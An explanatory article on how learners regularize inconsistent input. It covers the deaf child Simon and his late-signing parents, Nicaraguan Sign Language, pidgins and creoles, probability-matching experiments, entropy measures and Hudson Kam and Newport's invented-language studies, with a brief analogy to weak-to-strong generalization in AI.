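# How learners can exceed inconsistent teachers: evidence from language regularization

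## What does it mean for a learner to exceed its teacher?

Adults usually pass a language on to their children accurately. Most of the known exceptions involve teachers who speak the language imperfectly. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, explain that people who learned a language as adults may, even after years of daily use, mark the past tense on one verb and omit it on the next, in sentences that equally call for it. Children who grow up hearing this kind of speech often settle on some of the forms and use them far more regularly than their parents do. Linguists and psychologists call this regularization, and they have studied it in families, in newly forming languages and in laboratory experiments with invented languages.

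A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. AI models learn much of what they do from text, answers and ratings that people supply, and engineers also train some models on the output of weaker ones. These teachers make mistakes too. A model that could only copy its teacher would never be more accurate than it, but some strong models become more accurate than the weaker models that taught them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

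### Consistency and correctness

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a learner departs from its teacher. Agreement with the teacher is how often the two make the same choice in the same situation. Agreement with the target is how often the learner matches the rule or answer it ought to reach, such as native usage in a language or the true label of a picture. Internal consistency is how often the learner makes the same choice when a situation recurs, whatever that choice is.

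An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose native speakers of some language put the ending *-ka* on every plural noun. A teacher who learned the language late uses *-ka* on 60% of plurals and a wrong ending, *-po*, on the other 40%, with no pattern to the errors. One learner copies those rates. Another always uses the dominant form, meaning the most frequent form in a given context, whether or not it is correct or makes up more than half of all uses. Now suppose the teacher uses the correct ending on only 40% of plurals.

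| Teacher's use of the correct ending | Learner | Same ending as the teacher | Correct ending | Share of the learner's commonest ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | copies the rates | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | always uses the dominant form | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | copies the rates | 52% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | always uses the dominant form | 60% | 0% | 100% |

If teacher and learner each choose endings independently at a 60/40 rate, they will choose the same ending for a given noun 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A learner who always uses the dominant form agrees with the teacher more often than one who copies the teacher's rates.

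The learners in the second and fourth rows are both perfectly consistent and both match the teacher on 60% of nouns, but one has outdone the teacher and the other has lost what the teacher got right. The teacher's and learner's speech alone can't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in what native speakers do. The bad outcome does occur in real life. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) recounts that Simon, a deaf child whose parents had learned American Sign Language late, consistently used their nonstandard handshape for vehicles.

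The teacher in this example makes random errors, which nobody can predict from the individual case. Systematic errors recur in recognizable kinds of cases. If the teacher put *-po* on every animal noun and *-ka* on everything else, the mistakes would be consistent, and a child who chose the dominant form for each kind of noun would reproduce them.

### Variation with and without a pattern

Not all variation in speech is error. English speakers alternate between "-ing" and "-in'" at the ends of words, and Hudson Kam and Newport point out that the choice depends on how fast and formal the speech is and on the speaker's age. In Glasgow, speakers pronounce the last sound of "cat" either as a *t* or as a catch in the throat. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) report in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* that this choice depends on the position of the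 word, the style of speech, and the speaker's age and social class. Linguists call variation conditioned when some feature of the context predicts, fully or in part, which form will appear. When nothing in the context does, the variation is unpredictable. Smith and colleagues regard unpredictable variation as rare or absent in natural languages, which is one reason the speech of late learners is such unusual input for a child.

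Variation in speech is often partly predictable. In the early stages of Hawaiian Creole English, most speakers put the subject first, then the verb, then the object. According to work by Bickerton and Givón that Hudson Kam and Newport summarize, Japanese speakers also used an order that put the verb last, and Filipino speakers also used one that put it first. A listener who knew a speaker's native language could predict which alternative order the speaker would use, but not in which sentences.

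A learner who meets variation of either kind may reproduce it or reduce it. Regularization means using a form more consistently than the input did. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for something else, a term in a training objective that makes complicated solutions costlier. That device goes by the name "complexity penalty" from here on.)

### Measuring consistency with entropy

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, define regularization as a fall in entropy, the measure of variability that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a set of forms that a speaker uses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

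H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A speaker who always uses the same form has an entropy of 0 bits. With two forms, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the speaker uses each half the time. It falls slowly at first as the speaker favors one form more, to 0.97 bits at a 60/40 split, 0.88 at 70/30, and 0.47 at 90/10. A learner therefore has to use one form almost all the time before entropy falls very far.

Ferdinand and colleagues illustrate the measure with four determiners, small words that accompany a noun as "the" does in English. If learners hear them at rates of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the input has 1.97 bits of entropy. A learner who then produces them at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has 1.36 bits, a drop of 0.61 bits, or 31% of the variation. The result would be the same whichever determiner got the 70%. Entropy measures only consistency, so a fall in it is not evidence that the learner has moved toward the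 target.

A learner can also remove variation without dropping any form, by tying each form to a context. Ferdinand and colleagues measure this with conditional entropy, which is the average entropy within each context, weighted by how common the context is. Suppose a learner hears the same four determiners at the same rates with every noun, but comes to use the first two only with one class of nouns and the other two only with a second class, using both determiners in each pair equally often. If 60% of nouns belong to the first class, the overall rates remain 30/30/20/20 and plain entropy stays at 1.97 bits. Conditional entropy falls from 1.97 bits to 1, because each noun class now has only two equally common determiners. By this definition the learner has regularized 49% of the variation, although a study that counted only how often each form occurs would find no change.

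### Guessing which light will flash

Psychologists studied how people respond to random variation before anyone ran experiments teaching people inconsistent artificial languages. In a typical experiment of the 1950s to 1970s, a participant watches two lights that flash one at a time and guesses which will flash next. Light A flashes 70% of the time and light B 30%, in random order.

When light A flashes on 70% of trials and light B on 30%, a participant who guesses A and B at those same rates is probability matching, which means reproducing alternatives at the rates at which they occurred. The guesses and flashes are independent, so both are A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both are B with probability 0.3 × 0.3, and the participant is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A participant who always guesses A is maximizing, which means always choosing the most frequent alternative, and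 is right 70% of the time. In general, if the more common light flashes with probability p, the probability of being right is higher for maximizing than for matching by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive for any p between one half and one. Overmatching falls between the two strategies, with the participant picking the more common light more often than it flashes but not always.

The maximizer's 70% and the matcher's 58% measure how well each predicts the lights, which serve as the teacher here. Whether the maximizer is also better at giving the true answer depends on what that answer is. Suppose A is the true answer on every trial, so the lights are a faulty teacher that is right 70% of the time. The maximizer, who always picks A, is then always right, while the matcher is right 70% of the time, no more often than the teacher. If B is the true answer on every trial, the maximizer is always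 wrong and the matcher is right 30% of the time.

Hudson Kam and Newport report in their review that adults in most of the early two-light experiments began to match the lights' frequencies after very little exposure. In 1957, Gardner found matching with two lights, at 60:40 and 70:30, but with three lights, at ratios such as 70:15:15 and 60:30:10, participants guessed the most common light more often than it flashed. In a similar experiment by Weir, half of the adults chose the more frequent option at least 90% of the time.

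Matching is less universal among adults than the older averages suggest. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid adults for correct predictions over 240 trials and classified each person by their last 60 choices. With two options at 70/30, 5 of 20 people maximized, 6 overmatched, and the other 9 matched or chose at random. With three options at 70/15/15, 12 of 20 maximized and only one matched. The difference persisted when they doubled the number of trials: 13 of 39 people maximized with two options and 26 of 39 with three. Saldana and colleagues suspect that people who match are looking for a pattern in the sequence and give up sooner when there are more options to track.

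The same researchers tested Guinea baboons, which maximized in both tasks when a wrong choice meant losing their food. When a wrong choice only led to a second attempt, most of the baboons touched the same place on the screen every time, which made their choice of shapes look random. Measured consistency therefore depends on which feature of the behavior the experimenter records.

Young children maximize more than adults do in many of these experiments, but researchers disagree about the ages. Bever found strong overmatching at 2 and 3 and very little maximizing at 4, while other researchers, using three options, found overmatching in children as old as 7. Plate, Fulvio and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Learning*, think averaging over a whole session may have caused some of the confusion. They had 31 children aged 4 to 11 and 32 adults look for coins behind eight rocks, one of which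 hid the coin 70% of the time. Most participants in both groups, 23 of the children and 26 of the adults, began by matching and moved toward maximizing during the session, and the adults did so more efficiently.

When very young children maximize, their high scores may also owe a good deal to persistence, which is rewarded in a 70/30 task. *Probability Learning*, a poster by Thoma, Newell and Schulze, reported interim results from 302 children and adults. Every age group was equally good at identifying the better location in the 70/30 task, but 3- and 4-year-olds stuck to one option more than older participants did, even when both options were rewarded equally often. A larger study by the same researchers, *Emerging adaptivity in probability learning* (2025), again found that 3- and 4-year-olds tended to repeat their choices, whereas children from about 6 varied theirs more.

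The ages at which children match or maximize also don't correspond closely to those in language learning. Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, note that 4- and 5-year-olds match when they press levers for rewards, yet children tend to maximize more than adults when learning an artificial language. The children in Hudson Kam and Newport's 2005 language experiment were 5 to 7 years old. Results with lights and levers therefore don't reliably predict what a child of a given age will do with an inconsistent grammar.

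### Inductive bias

A child who hears *-ka* on 60% of plurals and *-po* on 40% could conclude that the language has two plural endings that speakers mix at those rates, or that it has one and this speaker makes slips. More speech from the same person would not settle the matter, so the choice depends on what computer scientists and psychologists call inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. Gordon and DesJardins trace the idea to a definition that Mitchell gave in 1980. "Bias" in this sense does not imply a fault, and a learner without any could not generalize.

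Both people and machines can have learning biases. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) isolated the effect of a bias by comparing two neural networks with the same architecture and the same procedure for learning a new language. One started from ordinary initial settings. The other was first trained on many small artificial languages, drawn from a distribution that made simple rules more likely than complicated ones. On 56 languages new to both networks, the ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic model with a built-in bias toward simple rules, while the pretrained network came close to matching that model. Biases in large neural networks are seldom designed this deliberately. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes them as a collection of soft constraints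 from many sources, which make a network favor some generalizations without ruling out others.

The preference for simple rules presumably helped McCoy and Griffiths's network because simple rules generated the test languages. In a language with many real exceptions, the same preference could lead a learner to regularize forms that native speakers keep irregular.

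## Have children learned a language better than their parents used it?

The best-documented child who learned a language better than his parents used it is Simon, the deaf boy who adopted his parents' nonstandard handshape for vehicles. His parents, also deaf, both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15. Singleton (1989) first described him in a dissertation, *Restructuring of language from impoverished input*, and Singleton and Newport (2004) published the full case as *When learners surpass their models*. They tested Simon on ASL word structure at age 7 and compared him with his parents and eight children of native signers. His signing was much more regular than his parents', and he did as well as the other children on most of the forms tested.

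Cases like this are hard to find in hearing families, because a child whose parents speak a language imperfectly usually also hears it from neighbors, teachers and other children. Newport (2016) explains in *Statistical language learning* that the deaf community is different. Only 5 to 10% of deaf signers are native users of ASL, so many deaf children learn it from parents who learned it late, and some never meet a native signer. Simon's parents were his only source of ASL.

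### What Simon got right

The test covered verbs of motion, which in ASL can combine several meaningful parts in one sign. To describe a car passing a tree, a signer can move one hand along the car's path, in a handshape that stands for vehicles, while the other hand represents the tree. Each meaningful part is a morpheme, the smallest unit of language that carries meaning, like the "-s" in "cats". The test had seven categories of morpheme. Five concern the movement and where it takes place, and the other two are the handshapes for the moving object and for a secondary object such as the tree.

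Later summaries of the scores differ slightly. *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability* (Chen and Schuler, 2022) gives an average of 65% correct for the parents and 88% for Simon. Newport, who co-wrote the original study, puts the parents at about 70 to 75% and Simon at almost 90%. Simon scored well above his parents in both summaries, but scores varied widely between types of morpheme. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) report some of these differences in a paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, which fits a mathematical model to Simon's results.

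| What the figures measure | Each parent | Parents' average | Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and location morphemes, correct | 65–75% | – | about 20 points higher |
| Handshapes for secondary objects, correct | 43% and 37% | 40% | 59% |
| Handshape for planes, correct | 44% and 11% | 28% | 67% |
| Nonstandard handshape for vehicles | 67% and 47% | 57% | 73% |

For motion and location, the form Simon's parents used most often was correct, and Simon reached the level of the native signers' children. His parents were much less accurate with handshapes, and Simon's results were mixed. He was clearly more accurate than they were for secondary objects, but for moving objects as a group he used the correct handshape no more often than they did.

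### The vehicle handshape

Simon used his parents' incorrect handshape for vehicles. If he had been learning ASL from native signers without the researchers' knowledge, he should have picked up the standard handshape from them. According to Hudson Kam and Newport, Singleton and Newport took his use of the incorrect handshape as a sign that he was regularizing his parents' signing.

This is good evidence about where Simon got his handshape for vehicles, but weaker evidence that he regularized strongly. Hudson Kam and Newport describe his use of it as consistent, but his rate of 73% is only 6 points above his father's. The rise from 57% also depends on Mandelshtam and Komarova's stated assumption that Simon saw as much signing from his mother as from his father. If he saw more from his father, the rise was smaller. Even on their assumption, entropy fell only from 0.99 bits to 0.84, counting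 all his other vehicle handshapes as one alternative.

The handshape for planes is harder to explain. Simon's parents got it right 28% of the time on average and he got it right 67% of the time, so he appears to have boosted a minority form. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that a correct form can be the most common one even at such a low rate if the errors are spread over several wrong forms. For planes there would have to be at least three wrong handshapes, because if only two shared the remaining 72%, at least one would be more common than the correct one. Simon may instead have seen the standard form somewhere else. The evidence from the vehicle handshape doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that he hadn't learned that one form from native signers.

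Simon may also have had cues that helped him tell his parents' mistakes from their correct signing. Chen and Schuler note that late learners like his parents make more errors than native signers, make kinds of errors that are rare among native signers, and sign less fluently. A child might take these differences as signs that a signer is unreliable. But any such cues were not enough to keep Simon from using the wrong vehicle handshape.

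### Where Simon fell short

Hudson Kam and Newport report that classifiers, the handshapes that stand for kinds of objects, were the only class of morphemes Simon did not fully regularize, although he still used them more consistently than his parents did. Classifiers form a complicated system that even children with native-signing parents master late.

Singleton and Newport considered several reasons for the shortfall, which Mandelshtam and Komarova review. One is that the parents' most frequent handshape was sometimes wrong, so regularizing it made Simon less correct. Another is that inconsistent input slows learning. In that case, Simon at 7 was performing like a much younger child of native signers and might have caught up later. The complexity of the signs may also matter. Some classifiers stand for a whole category, such as vehicles, while others combine separate morphemes for an object's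 size and shape, and Simon did worse on these. Small error rates compound in such signs, so a child who gets each of three components right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole sign right only 73% of the time.

A single test at age 7 isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they differ on how Simon's signing would change later. If he was merely slow, his errors should have faded with more exposure to his parents' signing, but if he had settled on wrong forms because they were dominant, more exposure would only have entrenched them.

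### Other families

One child's case can show that a learner can outdo their teachers, but not how common this is. In work presented at a conference in 1996, Ross and Newport looked at Simon's signing over time and at three more deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late. Ross reported further results in 2001. Hudson Kam and Newport say that these parents signed even less consistently than deaf late learners, and that the children's signing was again much more regular than the signing they had seen.

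Four children in all are enough to show that Simon was not unique, but too few to estimate what share of children in this position would reach a native level or to find out what distinguishes those who don't. The work also came from a small group of researchers, whose fuller account of the other three children was still in preparation in 2009.

In 1988 Kotsinas described children in immigrant neighborhoods of Stockholm who had learned Swedish mainly from their parents and other immigrants, all of them late learners. The children's Swedish was more consistent than the adults', which varied a great deal from speaker to speaker, and forms that the adults used only some of the time were becoming a regular part of the children's grammar. Hudson Kam and Newport stress that the children spoke a modified version of their parents' Swedish, not the everyday Swedish of ethnic Swedes. Some of the children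 also learned Standard Swedish at school, but their own variety had already stabilized by then.

If the target is native speakers' Swedish, these children became more consistent without reaching it. Simon did the same with vehicles, though on a much smaller scale. But the Stockholm case has a weakness that Simon's doesn't. The children lived in a city full of native Swedish speakers and heard many different immigrants, so nobody could record everything each child had learned from or work out how far each child had departed from it.

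### Languages without native speakers

Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, began among adults who had no language in common. Sankoff and other linguists compared people who had learned it as adults with the first children to grow up speaking it. The adults used grammatical markers unpredictably and had several ways of expressing some meanings. Some of this variation varied with a speaker's age, sex or home region, but much of it occurred within each person's speech. The children's speech was more predictable. For example, they put a small word, *i*, before verbs in the same places as the adults did, but how often they used it depended on the kind of sentence. Researchers found similar changes in a related language, Solomon Islands Pijin.

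Tok Pisin had no earlier native speakers whose usage could serve as a target, so linguists can say that the children made the language more regular, but not that they corrected it. Linguists also compared generations rather than children with their own parents, so they cannot tell a child who regularized an inconsistent parent's speech from one who copied an unusually consistent parent.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

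Deaf children in Nicaragua had even less language to learn from. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 deaf students and had 100 by 1979. A vocational school for adolescents opened in 1980, and by 1983 the schools had more than 400 deaf students. The children all had hearing parents, and none of the children knew a deaf adult who signed. Their teachers tried to get them to speak Spanish and read lips, with little success. But the children gestured to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and their gestures developed into a rudimentary sign language. New students then learned it from those already there.

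Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, used this sequence of arrivals to find out who was adding grammar to the language. They filmed 24 deaf signers retelling a two-minute cartoon to a deaf peer. Thirteen had joined the signing community by 1983 and 11 later. Eight had joined before the age of six and a half, eight between then and 10, and eight after 10. The study used the earlier arrivals' signing as a proxy for the signing that the later arrivals had learned from. If adults with long experience were developing the language, the earlier arrivals should have used more of its grammar. If young learners were developing it, the later arrivals should have used more, especially those who had joined young.

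Senghas and Coppola wanted a feature that the children could not have taken from Spanish, so they chose one that spoken languages lack. Signers make many signs in a neutral place in front of the chest, but they can also direct a sign toward one side, which linguists call a spatial modulation. The location often links signs together. If a signer makes "see" and "pay" toward the same side, this can mean that the same man was both seen and paid. Senghas and Coppola counted every modulation and noted whether it marked a shared referent.

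Signers who had joined by age 10 made about 1.3 to 1.5 spatial modulations per verb, and those who had joined when they were older made 0.7. Signers who arrived in later years marked a shared referent 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for earlier arrivals, while other uses were about equally common in both groups (0.40 and 0.48). The share of modulations that marked a shared referent therefore rose from 57% among earlier arrivals to roughly 69% among later ones. Only signers who had joined by age 10 showed the increase.

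The later arrivals had been signing for 8 years on average and the earlier arrivals for 14, so Senghas and Coppola counted morphemes per minute to check whether the later arrivals were still learning the language. The later arrivals signed faster, at 234 to 194, so they were not struggling. In further work that was still under way, the later arrivals also understood a shared location as limiting who a sentence could be about, and the earlier arrivals did not.

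The later arrivals did more than use one form more often. They tied more of their modulations to one function, so the same sentence had fewer possible meanings, and they kept using space for other purposes at about the old rate. Young children learning an established language regularize too, but they eventually give up forms that adults don't use. The later arrivals kept the new usage, even though most were adolescents or older when the researchers filmed them.

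The study is limited by its small sample of 24 people in six groups, with only eight signers in each comparison within an age group. Senghas and Coppola also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the increases in shared-reference marking would miss the usual 5% threshold both among those who had joined before age six and a half and among those who had joined between then and age 10. The difference between all earlier and all later arrivals is better supported (p = .02).

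The recordings also can't show what any individual child had seen. They were made years after the later arrivals began to learn, and the earlier arrivals may have changed their signing in between. *From Seed to System*, a later paper on Nicaraguan Sign Language, notes that a learner never observes another person's grammar, only the sentences it produces. Nobody has a detailed record of the sentences that individual learners in Managua saw. The children were learning from each other as well as from older signers, so some of the new regularity may be a convention they worked out together. The study supports the claim that groups of young learners added structure, but it doesn't isolate what one child would have done with inconsistent input, and Simon's case comes closer to doing that.

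### Who makes a creole?

The Nicaraguan findings are relevant to an older argument about creoles. When adults with no common language need to communicate, they often develop a pidgin, which has a small vocabulary and little grammar. Creoles have larger vocabularies and more grammar, and most have native speakers. Some grew out of pidgins, while others arose without a stable pidgin. A creole's grammar differs from that of each language its creators spoke, so it must have come from somewhere else or from a mixture of sources.

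Bickerton's language bioprogram hypothesis, developed in the 1980s, proposed that children who hear a reduced system lacking some of the usual properties of human languages fill the gaps from innate knowledge of what languages are like. Many other creolists think adults contributed most of the grammatical forms. The adults could have carried them over from their native languages or reinterpreted structures in the language of the people in power, and some forms may reflect general tendencies in how people simplify and build languages. In *The Acquisition of Creole Languages*, Adone writes that most scholars in the debate favor the adult explanation and that Adone's own earlier work favored children, but concludes that both must have contributed.

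Some evidence supports the idea that children can invent structure. Deaf children who have no sign language to learn from develop gesture systems, called homesign, with regularities of order that their mothers' gestures lack. But Senghas and Coppola note that no single child is known to have created a complete language this way. In Nicaragua, too, a complete language took more than one wave of children to develop. They suggest that a child may not have enough time, since the ability to build grammar declines with age, and that successive groups of children can complete a language that the first group leaves unfinished.

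For most creoles, the historical evidence suggests that adults played a larger role. Hudson Kam and Newport cite work indicating that most of the early learners were adults in many places where creoles emerged. Children who came later would usually have heard a language that already had grammatical forms, so they would not have needed to invent them. Hawaiian Creole may be an important exception.

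Even if adults supplied every form, someone still had to make their use regular. Hudson Kam and Newport treat who did this as a separate question, the one that Simon's case and the Tok Pisin findings address. A child can make a marker regular without inventing it or knowing innately which marker a language should have. Some researchers suggested around 1980 that ASL goes through a kind of creolization in every generation, because so many deaf Americans learn it late and then pass on a degraded version to their children.

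Adults may also regularize language. Hudson Kam and Newport describe an Italian speaker who learned German as an adult. Whenever he used an indefinite article, he used *eine*, although German articles vary with the gender of the noun. This removed variation that native speakers maintain, making his German less like theirs, and he still left articles out unpredictably.

Records from the earliest years of contact languages are too sparse to show how much of the regularity came from children and how much from adults. Hudson Kam and Newport therefore invented small languages so they could control how inconsistent each learner's input was.

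## How do children and adults differ when taught the same inconsistent language?

Hudson Kam and Newport's invented language for adults had 36 nouns, 12 verbs, a word for "not" and two determiners, *ka* and *po*, each used with its own class of nouns. The verb came first, then the subject and the object, and a determiner followed its noun. "The girl falls" was *gern ferluka po*, or "fall girl" plus a determiner. The language allowed more than 13,200 sentences. Its grammar was regular except that determiners were randomly present or absent. Their presence didn't affect the meaning, and the same sentence could have a determiner one time and lack it the next.

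The adults watched short filmed scenes, heard a sentence describing each one and repeated it aloud. Nobody explained the grammar. After six sessions of just under half an hour each, they had a final day of tests. In the most important test, they saw a new scene, heard only the verb and had to supply the whole sentence. The 24 test sentences gave each person 36 chances to use a determiner or leave it out. The participants also pointed to one of four faces, from happy to sad, to rate how much each new sentence sounded like the language they had learned. On another test, which covered the regular parts of the grammar, adults averaged almost 15 out of 16 however erratic their determiners had been.

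### Adults copy a simple alternation

In the first experiment, published in 2005, 40 adults learned versions of the language in which determiners accompanied 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of nouns. On average they produced determiners at about the rate they had heard. An average near 60% could come from a group in which some people always used determiners and others never did, so Hudson Kam and Newport also looked at each person separately. Of the 27 adults who had heard an inconsistent version and knew enough words to take the production test, 23 used determiners inconsistently, as their input had. Three never used determiners and one always did. People also rated bare nouns as more acceptable the more of them they had heard.

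Hudson Kam and Newport also varied what the determiners meant. For half of the participants, the two noun classes were arbitrary. For the other half, one class contained countable things and the other contained substances such as sand and water. This difference did not affect how closely adults matched their input.

The adults did add one weak pattern. They used determiners more often the second time they mentioned a noun during the test than the first. The difference was about 21 percentage points among those who had heard determiners least often. English speakers do something loosely similar when they introduce "a dog" and then call it "the dog". But the adults didn't turn this into a rule. Even on second mentions, they used determiners 45%, 61% and 80% of the time, close to the 45%, 60% and 75% in the input.

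### How much inconsistency adults will tolerate

Simon's parents made scattered errors, sometimes using one of several wrong forms. In 2009 Hudson Kam and Newport tested whether errors like these would make adults regularize. They taught an inconsistent language to 60 adults, 12 in each of five groups, over eight sessions. Every group heard the main determiner for each noun class 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, one group heard no determiner, while the others heard one of 2, 4, 8 or 16 competing determiners, which occurred with both noun classes.

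| What adults heard on the other 40% of nouns | Share of each competitor | Entropy within a noun class |
|---|---|---|
| No determiner | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| 2 other determiners | 20% | 1.37 bits |
| 4 other determiners | 10% | 1.77 bits |
| 8 other determiners | 5% | 2.17 bits |
| 16 other determiners | 2.5% | 2.57 bits |

Adults who heard a determiner that was sometimes omitted again used it roughly as often as they had heard it. When a few other determiners competed with the main ones, adults used the main ones slightly more often than they had heard them. This rate rose with the number of competitors, reaching almost 90% with 16. The gap between adults' ratings of sentences with a main determiner and sentences with a competitor also widened as competitors were added.

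When these adults did not use a main determiner, many of them used only one or two of the competitors. Someone who used the main determiner 90% of the time and a single competitor 10% of the time would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 2.57 in the input. But different people favored different competitors, so Hudson Kam and Newport say that the competitors remained inconsistent across the group. A child growing up among such speakers would still hear a lot of variation.

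Hudson Kam and Newport doubt that adults do most of the regularizing in new languages. Early Tok Pisin had five alternative forms for marking an action as continuing, and adults in the experiment who heard about that many determiners used the main one only a little more often than they had heard it. The comparison is reasonable, but the participants had less than two weeks with the language and never had to converse in it. Adults who use a pidgin with one another for years might settle on shared forms for reasons that a laboratory test of individuals can't detect.

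### Rare forms that adults did learn

The adults who heard 16 competing determiners might have dropped them simply because they were rare. Each appeared only about 35 times in eight sessions, calculated from the stated number of sentences and repetitions. To check, Hudson Kam and Newport taught 11 more adults a language with the same 18 determiners at almost exactly the same overall rates, but made the choice of determiner depend on the noun. One common determiner always followed a particular set of 11 nouns, the other always followed a set of 9, and each of the remaining 16 nouns had its own rare determiner.

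These adults learned the rare determiners well. Counting any use above or below the input rates as a departure, about 16% of their noun phrases departed from the input, compared with 44% for the adults who had heard the same forms scattered at random. When they made mistakes, they were no more likely to substitute a common determiner than a rare one, so rarity alone was not enough to make adults regularize. Knowing the noun left no uncertainty about the determiner in this language, but about 2.6 bits of uncertainty (conditional entropy) in the scattered one.

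The two groups were not perfectly matched, since the 11 adults also remembered more of the nouns (9.8 out of 12, against 7.8). These adults may also have succeeded simply by memorizing each noun and its determiner as one long word. Several adults in the 2005 experiment seem to have done this with the word for "bird", the only noun they ever used with a determiner. If the 11 adults did the same, the result shows that adults can remember rare forms when they can attach them to particular nouns, which is a narrower ability than mastering a system of 18 determiners.

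### Teaching the language to children

Filmed lessons didn't work with young children in pilot tests, and the full vocabulary was too large for them. Hudson Kam and Newport therefore cut the language to 12 nouns, 4 verbs and one main determiner, *po*, and taught it live. An experimenter acted out scenes with toys and read the matching sentences aloud. She told the children that the language was called Sillyspeak and that she didn't speak it herself, so she didn't have to explain what the determiner was for. There were six lessons of 10 to 20 minutes and a day of tests, spread over nine days. The children learned in groups of two or three at their daycares and preschools but were tested individually. Adults went through the same procedure so that any difference between the two groups wouldn't be due to the simpler language.

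Sillyspeak had four versions in the 2009 paper. In one, *po* followed every noun in a sentence. In the other three, it followed 60% of nouns. The remaining 40% had no determiner in one version, either of two other determiners (20% each) in another, and any of four others (10% each) in the last. Forty children started and 30 finished, with an average age of 5 years and 10 months. Three of the other ten stopped attending, and seven could not remember enough nouns or produce any sentences. The results therefore describe the children who coped best with the task.

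On average, children and adults used the main determiner about equally often. The difference appeared only when Hudson Kam and Newport checked whether each person followed some pattern in all, or all but one, of their productions.

| Learners and what they heard | Number | Always main determiner | Never any determiner | Always one competitor | Own pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
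| Children, 100% main | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Children, 60% main, otherwise none | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Children, 60% main, 2 competitors | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Children, 60% main, 4 competitors | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All children** | **30** | **12** | **10** | **1** | **3** | **4** |
| Adults, 100% main | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults, 60% main, otherwise none | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
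| Adults, 60% main, 2 competitors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Adults, 60% main, 4 competitors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **All adults** | **16** | **4** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **10** |

Of the 30 children, 26 were systematic, compared with 6 of the 16 adults. Group averages can hide how systematic individual children were. Among the eight children who heard two competitors, five always used the main determiner and three never or hardly ever did. Together they averaged about 63%, almost exactly what probability matching would produce, although none of them was matching.

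The totals include people who heard *po* after every noun, and those who copied it faithfully had nothing to regularize. Without them, 19 of 22 children and 2 of 12 adults were systematic. But only 8 of those 22 children settled on the main determiner. If the target is a language in which *po* follows every noun, the other 11 systematic children were consistent but not correct. *Mathematical Modeling of Language Learning* (Rische, 2014), a thesis that fits a learning model to these results, similarly finds that the children used the correct form about as often as the adults did but were far more systematic.

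Later summaries make the children's behavior sound more uniform. Smith and colleagues describe children as eliminating all but one of the variants, which fits most of the children in the table. Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024), who also draw on other studies, write that the surviving variant is usually the one the children heard most often. That fits a minority of the children who heard inconsistent sentences, at least if "most often" refers to the determiners in the sentences themselves.

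### Patterns that nobody taught

Three children invented rules that were not present in what they had heard. One had heard *po* after every noun but used it only in transitive sentences, which have both a subject and an object. Another used *me*, apparently a blend of the competing forms *meg* and *te*, only in transitive sentences. The third put the main determiner after objects but never after subjects.

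These data can't show whether the children were using grammatical ideas such as "object". Hudson Kam and Newport raise this possibility but point out that cruder rules would give the same results. For example, a child who adds a determiner to the last noun whenever a sentence has two nouns will appear to be marking objects.

No adult who learned Sillyspeak invented a rule, but five adults in the scatter experiment did. All five attached particular determiners to particular nouns, whereas the children's rules applied to whole kinds of sentence or to positions within a sentence. Hudson Kam and Newport suggest that adults and children may change a language in different ways, with adults boosting a common form by degrees and children imposing a system. This is only a hint, because the comparison involves three children and five adults, and the two groups learned languages of very different sizes.

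### Why so many children dropped the determiner

Ten of the 30 children used no determiners at all. The way they learned the nouns may have encouraged this. The experimenter taught the nouns without determiners, going through the list 12 times, and each noun also occurred 18 times in sentences. A child in the 60% group without competitors therefore heard each noun with a determiner about 11 times out of 30. In a footnote to the 2005 paper, Hudson Kam and Newport put the figure at 35% of all noun presentations and offer it as a reason why learners in this group used fewer determiners than adults in the larger experiment.

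The noun with *po* was the dominant form within sentences, at 60%, but the bare noun was dominant across the whole course, at nearly two thirds. A child who always left the determiner out could therefore have been maximizing, if the child was counting every presentation. The drills affected the other versions too. Children in the "100%" group heard *po* with only 18 of a noun's 30 presentations, and in the groups with competitors the bare noun was slightly more common overall than the noun with *po*.

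Ten children never used a determiner, and six of them came from groups that heard one with every noun in every sentence. These six had never heard a bare noun in a sentence, so they could not have been choosing between variants they had heard there. They had either carried over the bare nouns from the drills or failed to learn the determiner. In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) cite this ambiguity as a reason not to include omission among the alternatives. They also suggest that the children's solutions may have varied because the language was hard. Their own later experiments used a simpler language.

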